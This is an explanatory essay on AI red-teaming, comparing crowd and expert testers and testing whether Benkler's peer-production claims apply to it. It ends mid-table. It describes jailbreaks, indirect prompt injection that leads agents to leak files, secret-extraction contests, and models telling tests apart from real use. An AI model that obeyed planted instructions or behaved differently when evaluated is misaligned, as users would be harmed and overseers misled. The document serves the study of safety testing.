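# Crowdsourced and expert red-teaming of AI models, and Benkler's claim about functional and creative work

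## What red-teaming is and who does it

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its faults. A tester might try to get a chatbot to repeat an ethnic stereotype, reveal a password that its developer told it to protect, or give harmful medical advice. AI companies give this work to their own staff and to hired specialists. They also open it to the public: volunteers, contest entrants and paid online workers, some of whom have never tested software before. Companies and governments treat the findings as evidence about how safe a model is.

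The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI red-teaming in its Generative AI Profile as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The 2023 US executive order on AI used much the same wording. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on the scope or structure of the exercise, or on how to assess it. Exercises called red-teaming can differ in who attacks the system, what counts as a success and whether anyone checks the results.

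### What the tester attacks

The target is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast amount of text and replies to whatever input, or prompt, it receives. In the glossary of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model from the system, which combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window, so that people can use it. A system may also include filters that block certain replies, and standing instructions from the developer that the user never sees ("you plan meals; respect every allergy the user mentions"). A deployed system is one that real users can already reach. Because a filter can block a harmful reply after the model produces it, a tester who sees only the final screen cannot tell whether the model avoided the harmful reply or a filter blocked it.

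An agent is a system that can also act. It might read a user's email, browse the web or run code with little or no human oversight.

Someone testing a deployed chat model can normally send messages and read the replies, as any customer can, but can't see the model's internal numbers, filters or standing instructions. The tester can rephrase a request, spread it over several turns, switch languages, wrap it in a story, or start a new conversation. Prompts meant to get past a system's safeguards are called jailbreaks. An attacker can also target an agent by planting instructions in a web page or forum post that the agent will read during its task, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A successful attack of this kind often makes the agent take an action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, and the tester may never message the agent directly.

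Organisers can also give some testers more access than others. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, runs a public contest site called the Arena. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that every model there has its safeguards on. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements sometimes test models with the safeguards off. Public and vetted testers may therefore be attacking quite different systems under the same model name, which matters when comparing their results.

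### One attempt from start to finish

A meal-planning assistant makes a harmless example. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes several public events, including a 2024 exercise with NIST that provides the setting. The details here are invented.

The organiser starts by asking the tester to get the assistant to recommend food that would be unsafe for the person it is advising. This instruction specifies a harm category, which is a class of bad output to test for, but not how to produce that output.

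The tester plays a user with a peanut allergy. She mentions the allergy once, chats for a while about budgets and cooking times, and then asks for a week of Indonesian dinners. The assistant suggests seven dishes, and Wednesday's comes with peanut sauce, so she submits the conversation.

Someone then has to decide whether the reply broke the rule, a step called adjudication. The judge should be someone other than the attacker, who has an interest in the answer (in many contests, a financial one). Peanut sauce for a person with a peanut allergy is easy to judge. Two careful judges could disagree about a dish that only some cooks make with peanuts, or a recipe that lists the sauce as optional.

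If the judge agrees with the tester, the reply counts as a violation. A report to the developer usually needs to go further and state a finding, which is a claim about what is wrong with the model, such as that the assistant loses track of allergies after a long conversation. A single unsafe meal suggestion is weak evidence for that claim, because language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority saw this in its latest public contest, where the same prompt to the same app sometimes drew out protected data and sometimes did not (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). A useful report on the meal planner would include the whole conversation, the version of the system, the number of times the tester repeated the attempt, and the results.

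Some contests have no human judge. In a capture-the-flag format, which the Singapore contest used, the organiser hides a piece of text in the system and a tester scores by extracting it, which a computer can check instantly. This format works much better for testing leaks of secret data than for testing bad advice or stereotypes, where there may be no secret text to extract and a person has to judge the reply.

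### Before release, after release, and fixed benchmarks

Red-teaming can take place before or after a system is released to the public. Testing before release lets the developer fix a fault or hold the product back. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI has described several of these efforts in the documents that accompany its models.

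When testers try a model that is already in use, they meet the same filters and instructions that a real attacker would meet. This also reduces the risk that the model behaves well only because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. However, a developer may change the system a week after someone reports a fault, and anyone who then tries to repeat the attempt is testing a different system.

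Many public tests fall in between. Singapore's contestants attacked simulated apps, and Gray Swan builds simulated environments in which an agent can misbehave without harming anyone. The simulated product exists only for the contest, but it may run on a model that millions of people use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to every model in the same form. For the meal planner, it might be five hundred written questions about allergies, with an answer key. The scores are easy to compare and reproduce. But the questions stay the same whatever the model replies, while a red-teamer who meets a refusal tries something else. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, makes this its main argument for contests. CAISI points out in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that real attackers keep looking for new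 methods and adapt them to the particular defence they face, so security tests have to keep changing too.

Red-teaming's adaptability makes its results harder to interpret than a benchmark score, which comes from a known set of questions. If fifty people attack a meal planner for a week and find nothing, the planner may be sturdy, or the testers may have been unskilled, bored or all trying the same trick. A large number of violations is also, by itself, weak evidence of how often ordinary users will come to harm, since the testers were looking for trouble.

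### Crowds and experts

Crowd testing is red-teaming by many people who answer an open call as volunteers, contest entrants or paid crowdworkers. Expert testing is red-teaming by a small group the organiser picks for security skill or knowledge of a field such as medicine or biology. The two can be combined. For example, NIST suggests that experts could modify or verify prompts written by members of the public.

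People use the word "expert" for at least three kinds of knowledge. An attack specialist knows how to get past safeguards. A field specialist knows when an answer is dangerous. For example, a dietitian would see that a menu could harm someone with kidney disease, while a security researcher might miss this. *Reality Check* (2025) counts both as expert red-teamers. The third kind of knowledge comes from living with a harm. Someone with coeliac disease may spot a risk of contamination that the dietitian misses, and Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, note that users from marginalised groups may worry most about harms such as misgendering or coded hate speech, which testing programmes rarely write into their procedures. NIST places lived experience with the general public and keeps "expert" for specialists. A crowd can therefore contain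 considerable expertise that its organiser did not recruit for and may not notice.

Job titles are also an unreliable guide to skill. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming, including in-house testers, outsourced testers, engineers and product managers. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. The top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that comparing "crowd" with "expert" partly means comparing two ways of recruiting, with a wide range of skill within each group.

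Kennedy and colleagues make the usual argument for including the public in red-teaming. In-house teams may know too much about the system to test it blind, tend to look for harms the developer has already named, and are often not diverse enough to think of others. Including the public is meant to improve coverage, the share of a model's existing faults that a test finds. The 2024 exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues include several employees of Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that organised the events, so they have a stake in the method. Their argument is plausible, but whether the extra people find extra faults is an empirical question.

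### From war games to chatbots

Red-teaming began in the military, where a red team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. Computer security then adopted the practice, using teams that simulate break-ins. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that these origins still shape the work by encouraging testers to think of harm as something an attacker causes. A meal planner that fails to account for an allergy doesn't fit this picture well, because nobody attacked it and the person harmed is an ordinary customer.

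Companies began applying red-teaming to language models in the early 2020s, and governments soon took it up too. A 2023 executive order defined the term for US agencies, and the European Union's AI Act also includes red-teaming.

By late 2026, start-ups, AI developers, non-profits and public bodies all organise crowd tests. Gray Swan relaunched its Arena on October 20 with its largest contest so far, on indirect prompt injection, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its chat channel has about 15,000 members, though that probably overstates the number of testers. An earlier Gray Swan contest drew just over 400 participants, who made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. The paper on indirect prompt injection by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), also based on a large public competition, has authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and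 the US and UK government institutes for AI testing. Developers, contest organisers and government evaluators work closely together in this field, and outsiders depend heavily on what they choose to publish. Singapore's contest had just over 80 participants, but they came from 14 Asian countries and worked in regional languages as well as English.

Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking AI agents takes far more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If that is right, the people entering red-teaming contests in 2026 are becoming more like the specialists, and results from earlier chatbot red-teaming may not describe them well.

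Besides these contests, some companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI has raised its top reward to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Microsoft works with experts through its External Red Team Alliance of universities, researchers and regional specialists, which *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced in July. OpenAI also built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to use on its own models, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026).

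### The question in two parts

If an organiser names a harm category in advance and defines what counts as a violation, are the crowd's findings as dependable as those of expert testers? Answering this requires a measure of dependability, such as whether independent judges agree on the violations and whether a second group of testers would find the same faults.

Testers often have to invent attacks when nobody can say beforehand what a successful one will look like, or even what kind of fault there is to find. There is a theoretical reason to expect crowd findings to get worse under these conditions. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler is credited with the claim that loosely organised volunteers do better at functional work, such as software, than at creative work, such as a novel. Practitioners divide along a similar line. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use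 collections of attack prompts, and found that some treated red-teaming as classification and others as exploration, depending largely on the discipline they had trained in.

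## What Benkler said about functional and creative work

Benkler's claim is about peer production, his term for work by people who choose their own tasks, have varied motives and work without direction from an owner or a contract. The standard examples are Linux, a free operating system, and Wikipedia. Functional work can be judged by whether it does its job, while the quality of creative work depends on taste and coherence.

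Some of Benkler's writing leans towards the claim, but the sentence it is most often based on is about something else. When he explains why some volunteer projects stall, he mostly talks about how well the work splits into pieces. His main example of a product that volunteers struggle to write together is the textbook, and a high-school physics textbook is about as functional as a book can be.

### The sentence from 2006

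In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and the Nature of the Firm* (2001), Benkler suggested that future research compare information products made under different forms of organisation. He offered a theory of why volunteers could compete with firms, but left open how the two groups' products would differ.

The sentence itself comes from *The Wealth of Networks* (Benkler, 2006), published five years later. Benkler writes there that free software was critical to getting peer production recognised because software is "a functional good with measurable qualities". He adds that people can test it, more or less authoritatively, against its commercial rivals, and that free software has often won. He cites users' choices as evidence. About 70 percent of web servers ran on Apache, a free program, and Google and Amazon ran theirs on Linux. He thinks it would have been absurd for such companies to risk more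 failures just to save a few hundred thousand dollars in licence fees.

In that sentence, "because" introduces the reason people noticed peer production, which they had been slow to do. Benkler (2005), in *Common Wisdom*, a paper on educational materials, recalls that economists, businesses and regulators first responded to free software by saying that it wasn't really happening, and then that there was something special about software. He disagreed with both responses. Software's measurable quality helped him answer people who doubted that volunteers could make anything good. Volunteers might still do just as well when nobody can measure the result, but they would have a harder time proving it.

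The next pages of the book also fit poorly with the stronger claim, because they cover peer production outside software. In NASA's Clickworkers project, members of the public marked craters on maps of Mars, a few minutes at a time. More than 85,000 people visited the site in its first six months and made 1.9 million entries. In the project's own analysis, the averaged markings were virtually indistinguishable from those of an experienced geologist. Benkler then discusses Wikipedia and Second Life, an online world whose users had made more than 99 percent of its objects and all of its story lines. He compares these users' work to a screenwriter's.

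Benkler's evidence of quality gets thinner as the products get more creative. For the craters, he cites a comparison with a geologist. For Wikipedia, he cites the journal *Nature*'s comparison of 42 science articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which found no great difference in accuracy. For the Second Life stories, his only evidence is that thousands of people subscribed. We would expect this pattern whether creative quality is hard to measure or the stories were bad, so these examples can't show which is true.

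Some of Benkler's critics understood him to be claiming nearly the opposite. In *Limits of Peer Production*, Kreiss, Finn and Turner used his work and that of the media scholar Henry Jenkins to map a consensus about peer production. One tenet they list is that peer production suits all domains of social activity equally well. They were describing a school of thought and not Benkler alone, but they probably would not have chosen him as a leading representative of it if he had been known for drawing a sharp line between software and art.

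### From a point about proof to a point about suitability

Hill and Monroy-Hernández (2013) give the stronger reading in *The Cost of Collaboration for Code and Art*, a study of an online community for young programmers. They credit Benkler with the argument that peer production may be particularly well suited to functional works such as operating systems, and they end the sentence with his own words about software being functional and measurable. Benkler used those words to explain why peer production won recognition. Using them to explain what peer production is good at makes a different claim, even with the hedge "may".

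An online encyclopedia entry on peer production similarly says Benkler proposes that peer production may make functional works such as encyclopedias more proficiently than creative works. The entry cites a 2014 draft of Benkler, Shaw and Hill's chapter *Peer Production* (2015). This attribution is second-hand, and the chapter's introduction makes a weaker claim. In the extract reprinted in The Living Library's *Peer Production*, Benkler, Shaw and Hill mention "functional information goods like software or encyclopedias" and argue that existing theories of how such goods are made could not easily explain peer production. They don't contrast these goods with creative work. Hill worked on both the 2013 study and the chapter, so the stronger reading may have passed from one to the other, though this is a guess.

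Benkler comes closest to stating the claim himself in *Common Wisdom*. After listing the successes of peer production, he says that it has spread to most corners of the Web, but not all. For example, he says, there are still no good collaborative alternatives to novels. This is a single sentence about the situation in 2005, and the word "still" suggests that he did not consider it a law. The rest of the paper is about textbooks, and it offers an explanation that would also apply to novels.

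### Modules, granularity and integration

Benkler's explanation uses three ideas, which he sets out in general form in *The Economics of Social Production*, the fourth chapter of his 2006 book. Modularity is the extent to which a project breaks down into components that people can produce independently and assemble later. Granularity is the size of those components, measured by the time and effort one person needs to make one. Integration is the work of combining the components into a finished whole, which includes keeping out incompetent or malicious contributions.

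Benkler's general rule is that the number of potential contributors falls as the smallest usable contribution grows. For example, rating a comment on the technology news site Slashdot took about five minutes, while helping to fix a bug in a free program took hours, so more people could do the rating even if both jobs had needed the same knowledge. In *Common Wisdom*, Benkler adds that a larger pool is more likely to contain someone with the skill, motivation and time for a given job.

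Integration limits how small the modules can be. If fitting a piece into the whole takes more effort than the piece is worth, the project is better off without it, and smaller modules mean more pieces to fit. A project therefore needs modules small enough for busy volunteers but large enough to be worth integrating. This is easy for crater marking, because a computer can average the marks. A novel may have no suitable module size. A stranger can write one sentence of a novel in a minute, but someone then has to make it fit the narrator's voice, the plot and what each character knows at that point, which could easily take longer than writing the sentence. Benkler doesn't work through the case of the novel himself, but his account of textbooks suggests the same difficulty.

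Benkler looked at several attempts to write open textbooks. The largest, Wikibooks, had just under 10,000 modules two and a half years after its launch. Wikipedia had more than ten times as many articles when it was two years old. Only nine of Wikibooks' English school textbooks had reached an advanced or complete state, and in most of these one person had done nearly all the writing. The most successful book on the site was a cookbook with 1,301 chapters, each in effect a single recipe that didn't need to be consistent with the others.

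A South African project, Free High School Science Texts, got further by giving up some of the freedom that defines peer production. Its founder, the physics graduate student Mark Horner, and a small core team recruited volunteers, assigned them modules, gave them detailed instructions and checked on them every month. Each module was 8 to 20 pages long and covered a single principle. Horner estimated that writing one took at least ten hours for someone who taught the material regularly, and probably much more for anyone else. Many volunteers dropped out, but Horner thought smaller modules would have been too hard to combine into chapters. Once a chapter's modules were ready, one author went through the whole chapter to make the style and emphasis consistent. After three years the physics book was almost finished.

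Benkler places textbooks between novels and encyclopedias in how easily they can be divided up. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that what matters is whether the work is functional or creative. A physics textbook serves a practical purpose, and a physicist can check whether its equations are right. The South African book also had to meet official requirements for content and form, which gave it something close to a written specification. According to Horner, these requirements made the work harder to share out, because the modules had to be more consistent with one another than Wikipedia articles do.

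Second Life is the reverse case, a creative product that divides easily. Benkler uses it in *Common Wisdom* to answer people who thought a game's story needs a coherent teller. One user could build a village and another could stage an alien abduction, and neither had to know the other's story. Hill and Monroy-Hernández mention the Johnny Cash Project, which assembled thousands of drawings by the public into a music video that received a Grammy nomination. As they point out, each participant supplied a small, well-defined piece of someone else's broader vision, so the organiser had decided how the pieces would fit together before anyone started drawing.

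These examples fit Benkler's conditions better than they fit the functional-creative distinction, but there are only a few of them, and he chose them to make a point. The textbook evidence dates from 2005, when the projects were young, and the explanation for their slow progress relies heavily on what one organiser told him.

### Uncertain problems and tacit knowledge

In some of his later work, Benkler seems to argue the opposite of the popular claim. In *Peer Production and Cooperation*, a 2016 handbook chapter, he argues that the advantages of peer production grow as a problem becomes more uncertain and as the knowledge it requires becomes more tacit, intuitive or creative. Tacit knowledge is what people know but can't put into words. For example, someone who can ride a bicycle can't teach another person to ride just by writing instructions.

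Benkler argues that a manager assigning a task needs a description of the task and of the available people and resources, and that a buyer needs something similar to set a price. Any such description loses information because it simplifies. The loss hardly matters for routine work, but when nobody knows which approach will succeed or who is best placed to try it, the missing details may be the important ones. Contracts also become difficult to write, because the buyer doesn't know whom to hire, what to ask for or how to measure the work. Peer production avoids much of this because a person with an idea can try it without first explaining it to a boss or a funder.

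Benkler illustrates the point with Eric von Hippel's research on innovation by product users. Physicians who had reached the limits of existing surgical technique developed the first heart-lung machines, and farmers developed self-moving irrigation systems. Both groups were solving problems that manufacturers did not know existed. Firms got involved later, once the designs had settled enough for someone to describe them.

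Equipment costs also matter in this account. If a project needs an expensive assembly plant, a managed organisation will tend to do better, whatever kind of knowledge the work requires. Benkler's example of work with low capital costs is writing a song. Songwriting also requires creative knowledge, so for both reasons it should suit peer production very well, as should writing a novel.

This is compatible with the missing novels because Benkler keeps his earlier condition. He writes that larger and more complex problems will attract peer production as long as the work can still be broken into modules. A hard software problem can require a great deal of intuition and still be divided among different people, whereas a novel requires intuition and mostly can't be divided. One position describes the knowledge that goes into the work, and the other describes the structure of the product.

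They also involve different comparisons. The 2016 argument is about volunteers' advantage over firms and markets, which lose information when they describe work in order to assign it or pay for it. A collaborative novel is usually compared with the work of a single author, who doesn't have to describe her tacit knowledge to anyone, so the argument gives no reason to expect a group to do better than her. A growing advantage over firms also doesn't mean that volunteers' results are improving. Both could do worse as a problem becomes more uncertain, with firms' results declining faster.

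There is still some tension between the two positions. Benkler treats uncertainty and modularity as separate matters, but people need some idea of a project's shape to divide it up, and the more uncertain the problem is, the less likely they are to have one. Free software partly gets around this because someone usually writes a working program first, which others can then add to. Benkler gives no way of telling in advance which uncertain problems can be divided, and that makes the theory hard to test.

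The evidence is also thin. Benkler places the different forms of organisation on a diagram according to uncertainty, type of knowledge and capital, but he bases their positions on reasoning rather than data. He says that nobody has formally measured how much peer production contributes to the internet economy. His most consistent figures again come from software, such as Apache's 55 percent share of web servers in January 2013. Outside software, he notes that photo-sharing sites such as Flickr had overshadowed Corbis, a traditional supplier of stock photographs. Photographs are creative work, but each one stands alone, so the modularity condition would predict this success. He also now classes the Mars crater project as crowdsourcing because its organisers specified the task in advance, so one of his best examples from 2006 no longer counts as peer production by his own definition.

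### The Scratch study

Hill and Monroy-Hernández tested the functional-creative distinction directly. They used data from Scratch, a website hosted at MIT where young people share animations and games they build from code blocks, images and sounds. Any user can download someone else's project, change it and share the result, called a remix. Most projects contain both code and art, so the researchers could compare collaboration on each within a single community.

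Their data covered every project shared between March 2007 and April 2011, except those that their creators had taken down or whose files the researchers could not analyse. This left about 1.27 million projects, of which 17 percent were remixes. They measured a project's quality by the number of "loveits", the site's version of likes, that it received in its first year. They measured how functional it was by its number of code blocks, and how artistic it was by its number of images and sounds.

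They then fitted a statistical model that predicts loveits from these features. In simplified form it is:

log(expected loveits) = a + b·log(blocks) + c·log(media) + r·remix + p·log(blocks)·remix + q·log(media)·remix + controls

Here "remix" is 1 for a remix and 0 for an original project. The controls are the user's age, gender, time on the site and earlier loveits. The important terms, p and q, measure how the difference between remixes and originals changes as a project contains more code (p) or more media (q). If collaboration suits code but not art, p should be positive and q negative.

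That is what they found, with estimates of 0.059 for p and −0.305 for q. When they controlled for the number of views, to separate how good a project was from how many people had seen it, the estimates shrank to 0.021 and −0.103 but kept their signs.

The media effect is large. For an otherwise average project with one image or sound, the model without views predicts 0.14 loveits for a remix and 0.11 for an original. With 44 images and sounds, which is more than 90 percent of projects have, it predicts 0.18 for a remix and 0.35 for an original. (One sentence in the results states this the wrong way round, but the numbers and the rest of the paper agree.)

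The code effect is much smaller. More code reduced the penalty for collaborating but did not remove it. Remixes with a typical amount of media had fewer predicted loveits than comparable originals at every level of code that Hill and Monroy-Hernández plotted. The coefficients imply that a remix with 3 blocks would get roughly 70 percent as many loveits as a similar original, and a remix with 237 blocks roughly 90 percent. Hill and Monroy-Hernández were surprised that remixes did worse overall, since they describe themselves as supporters of remixing.

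These results need to be read with caution. More than 80 percent of projects received no loveits, so the model is mostly predicting differences of a fraction of a loveit. Loveits also depend on who happens to see a project and on what is already popular. The researchers found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis with "favorites", a less visible kind of bookmark, but favorites also reflect what users liked. Expert judges might have ranked the projects differently. Most users gave their age as 8 to 17, and it is unclear how far their tastes or working habits carry over to adults.

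Remixing is also a weak stand-in for peer production. Other users had remixed only 10.9 percent of the projects, and only 1.4 percent more than once. Typically, then, one child altered another's finished project, perhaps without the two ever communicating, whereas thousands of programmers coordinate their work on Linux. The researchers also could not see which part of a project a remixer had changed, so a remix full of pictures might differ from the original only in its code. Code can also serve artistic ends, just as a picture can be a working part of a game.

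Hill and Monroy-Hernández suggest two explanations for the gap between code and media. Code in Scratch may be more modular, so that people can add to a program without disturbing the rest of it, while new pictures spoil a project's consistency. Or users may see a change in code as an objective improvement but judge a change in pictures by taste. These explanations correspond closely to Benkler's modularity and his remark about measurable quality, and the study doesn't provide a way to distinguish between them. If the problem is a lack of modularity, better tools for dividing up artistic work should help. If the problem is subjective judgment, those tools may do little, and the project's organiser needs a better way to decide what counts as good.

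### Duguid on quality outside software

In *Limits of Self-Organization* (2006), Paul Duguid focused on how volunteer projects ensure quality. He argued that people trust "laws of quality" taken from open-source software, and that these laws may not hold for other goods. He thought peer production would need new ways to guarantee quality if it were to spread to other kinds of information.

The best-known belief of this kind comes from the programmer Eric Raymond. As Hill and Monroy-Hernández put it, he suggested that contributors will find and fix a program's shortcomings until it surpasses what firms or individuals make. This is plausible for software because many faults are easy to notice. When a program crashes or prints the wrong total, the person using it has a reason to complain, and someone else can write a fix and run the program to see whether it works. A wrong date in a biography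 has no such visible effect, and most readers won't notice it because they looked the date up to learn it.

One of Benkler's own examples shows how this can happen. In 2004 Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, criticised Wikipedia's article on Alexander Hamilton. Biographers disagree about whether Hamilton was born in 1755 or 1757, and the article gave 1755 without mentioning the doubt. Volunteers corrected the reference within hours of his criticism and cleaned up the rest within about a week. Benkler takes this as proof that Wikipedia's correction mechanism works, and notes that other major online encyclopedias, such as Encarta, had made the same mistake.

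The repair was impressively fast, but a professional encyclopedia editor had to prompt it. Until then the volunteers had left the date alone, though any of them could have changed it. Benkler also cites an IBM case study which found that Wikipedia's users typically reversed vandalism, including the deletion of whole articles, within minutes. Almost any reader can see that an article has disappeared, but seeing that 1755 is in doubt requires knowing the biographies.

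## Whether the claim applies to red-teaming

Benkler was writing about software, encyclopedias and textbooks, not about AI. Getting from the claim attributed to him to a prediction about red-teaming takes three premises:

1. Crowd testing is a form of peer production.
2. Peer production does better at functional work than at creative work.
3. Checking a model against known criteria is functional work, while inventing attacks is creative work.

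If all three are true, crowds should be reliable when they check known criteria and less reliable when they have to invent attacks.

The premise about functional and creative work is doubtful, because Benkler's examples better fit the rule that volunteers do well when a project splits into pieces that people can make separately. Red-teaming splits up very easily, since one tester's attack doesn't have to match another's in style or plot. In that way, a collection of attacks is more like a cookbook than a novel. Even if inventing attacks is creative work, it may be a kind that volunteers do well. The other two premises depend on how organisers run crowd tests and on what people mean by "creative".

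### Which crowd tests are peer production

In his 2016 handbook chapter, Benkler compares several ways of spreading work among many people by four criteria: whether participants decide what the task is, whether they carry it out, whether social motives matter much, and whether project governance is separate from ownership and contract. Full peer production, such as Linux or Wikipedia, meets all four.

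Crowdsourcing in Benkler's narrow sense fully leaves only one thing to the crowd, which is carrying out the task. His main example is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, such as labelling images, for a small payment each. In a prize competition, entrants also design their own solutions, and some want the status of winning as well as the money, but a client still defines the goal.

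Benkler treats deciding on the task as a single question. For red-teaming it helps to split it into who chooses the harm to look for and who chooses the attack. Five common kinds of crowd test then compare as follows:

| Kind of crowd test | Who chooses the harm | Who chooses the attack | Main motives | Who is in charge | Closest form in Benkler's scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid crowdwork | Organiser, sometimes loosely | Worker | Pay | Organiser | Narrow crowdsourcing |
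| Public event with set challenges | Organiser | Participant | Curiosity, public spirit, sometimes prizes | Organiser, with the AI companies' consent | Prize competition, often with little or no prize |
| Prize arena | Organiser | Entrant | Money and status | Organiser and sponsors | Prize competition |
| Bug bounty | Company | Researcher | Money and status | Company | Prize competition |
| Volunteers who pick their own targets and share results | Volunteer | Volunteer | Curiosity, fun, worry about harm | Nobody in particular | Peer production, but with little integration |

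How well the claim fits paid crowdwork depends on the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints two sets. For a 2021 study, Meta told crowdworkers to get a chatbot to use offensive language, which it defined as hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. It limited each message to 30 words and had the workers mark each reply as acceptable or not. Anthropic's 2022 instructions were much looser. Anthropic asked workers to make the AI "behave badly" and gave example topics, but encouraged them to make up their own.

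Even Meta's workers had to think of something to write, unlike people who label images. Benkler also says that in narrow crowdsourcing no single contribution could solve the whole problem. In red-teaming, however, one successful attack can be a complete result. Paid red-teaming is therefore a somewhat unusual case of crowdsourcing, and Anthropic's version is more unusual than Meta's.

Public events often draw volunteers, whose motives may resemble those of Wikipedia's editors. More than 2,000 people took part at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Kennedy and colleagues describe the 2024 exercise with NIST, in which participants tried to produce as many violations as possible from three language models. But the volunteers don't run these events. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that organisers have to negotiate access with the AI companies and depend on their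 goodwill for useful results.

Red-teaming is quite different from peer production, because volunteers at a red-teaming event can't take the model elsewhere. In one of Benkler's examples, the volunteer editors of Wikitravel, a travel guide, disliked the policies of the company that owned the site, so they copied everything they had written to a new site, Wikivoyage.

Prize arenas fit Benkler's category of prize competitions almost exactly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success, and entrants attacked AI agents however they liked. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

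In a bug bounty, the company usually acts as the client. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a bounty with rewards of up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to many forbidden questions. The organisers gave participants the test questions and the marking scheme because they found that this improved the submissions, so the goal was about as explicit as it could be. However, a programme called a bug bounty may be more like a contest than a standing offer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls Gray Swan's latest event a public bug bounty, but it lasts three weeks.

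These cases seem fairly typical. Feffer and colleagues collected 38 red-teaming exercises with human testers and sorted them where the published accounts had enough detail. Twenty-one exercises targeted specific categories of harm and 5 were open-ended. Testers were free to choose their methods in 16 and restricted in 4. Twelve exercises offered money and 2 offered other incentives. Testers worked individually in 14 and in teams in 5. Usually, then, an organiser names the harm and people look for it individually, for money, using methods they choose. The sample includes both expert and crowdsourced exercises, but it leaves out fixed jailbreak prompts like those volunteers share online, so it may understate the amount of informal red-teaming.

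### The volunteers who come closest

The best candidates for peer production are people who attack models in their spare time and post the results. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) is an interview study of 28 of them, carried out in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. It reports that most attacked models mainly out of curiosity or enjoyment, and that many also worried about what the technology might do. They chose their own targets, borrowed each other's prompts and were careful to give credit. One compared the work to improvised theatre, with people in group chats working the same idea over and over.

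This meets most of Benkler's conditions but involves very little integration. Most interviewees had no system for tracking their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should have one. The community's knowledge was mostly in screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack. A few people gathered examples into blog posts, but nobody maintained anything like Linux's code base, where a contribution has to work with the existing code before it is added.

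Without shared checking, prompts posted online may not be reliable. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined jailbreak prompts posted online and found that amateurs did most of the sharing, with no assurance that the prompts worked. Commenters often discussed whether they did. *PrompTrend* (2025) tested prompts from several platforms and measured success rates of 2.8 percent for those from Discord, 2.1 percent for Reddit and 1.3 percent for GitHub. Some of the prompts may have worked until developers fixed the faults they exploited, but the figures suggest that someone who collects prompts from forums would need to run them again before treating them as findings.

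Professional testers still learned from these volunteers, even though the volunteers didn't produce a dependable record of their ideas. One interviewee on a company red team said the team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and did what people on Twitter were doing.

### Duplicated effort, secrecy and money

If most crowd tests are prize competitions or narrow crowdsourcing, we may learn little about them from the strengths and weaknesses of peer production. Prize competitions pay for results, not effort. Benkler (2017) points out in *Peer Production, the Commons, and the Future of the Firm* that this shifts the cost of experimenting to the entrants and wastes much of the work that doesn't win.

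In red-teaming, much of the waste is likely to be repetition. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 900 each, but far fewer different ideas. When the organisers grouped the successful attacks by similar wording, they found clusters of nearly identical prompts that entrants had used for five or more different goals. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study in which 95.3 percent of participants in the groups that the researchers labelled "expert" imitated existing jailbreak prompts to some degree.

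The number of attempts can greatly exaggerate how thoroughly a crowd has searched when many of them repeat each other. If two entrants who can't see each other's work find the same fault, that is still some evidence that the fault is real and easy to find, but the evidence is much weaker if they both copied the trick from the same forum.

Contest rules also affect how much entrants tell each other. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which the organisers offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone could "steal" the prize by finding a shorter one. The top scorer overall won $8,000. An entrant with a good method therefore had a reason to keep it secret until the contest ended.

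Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the effect of this kind of secrecy in a field experiment with 733 people. The participants had two weeks to write an algorithm for a problem in computational biology, and the researchers randomly assigned them to groups with different rules. In one group, nobody could see anyone else's solutions until the contest ended. In another, the whole group could see every solution as soon as someone submitted it. A third group had a mixture of the two rules.

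| | Secret until the end | Shared at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
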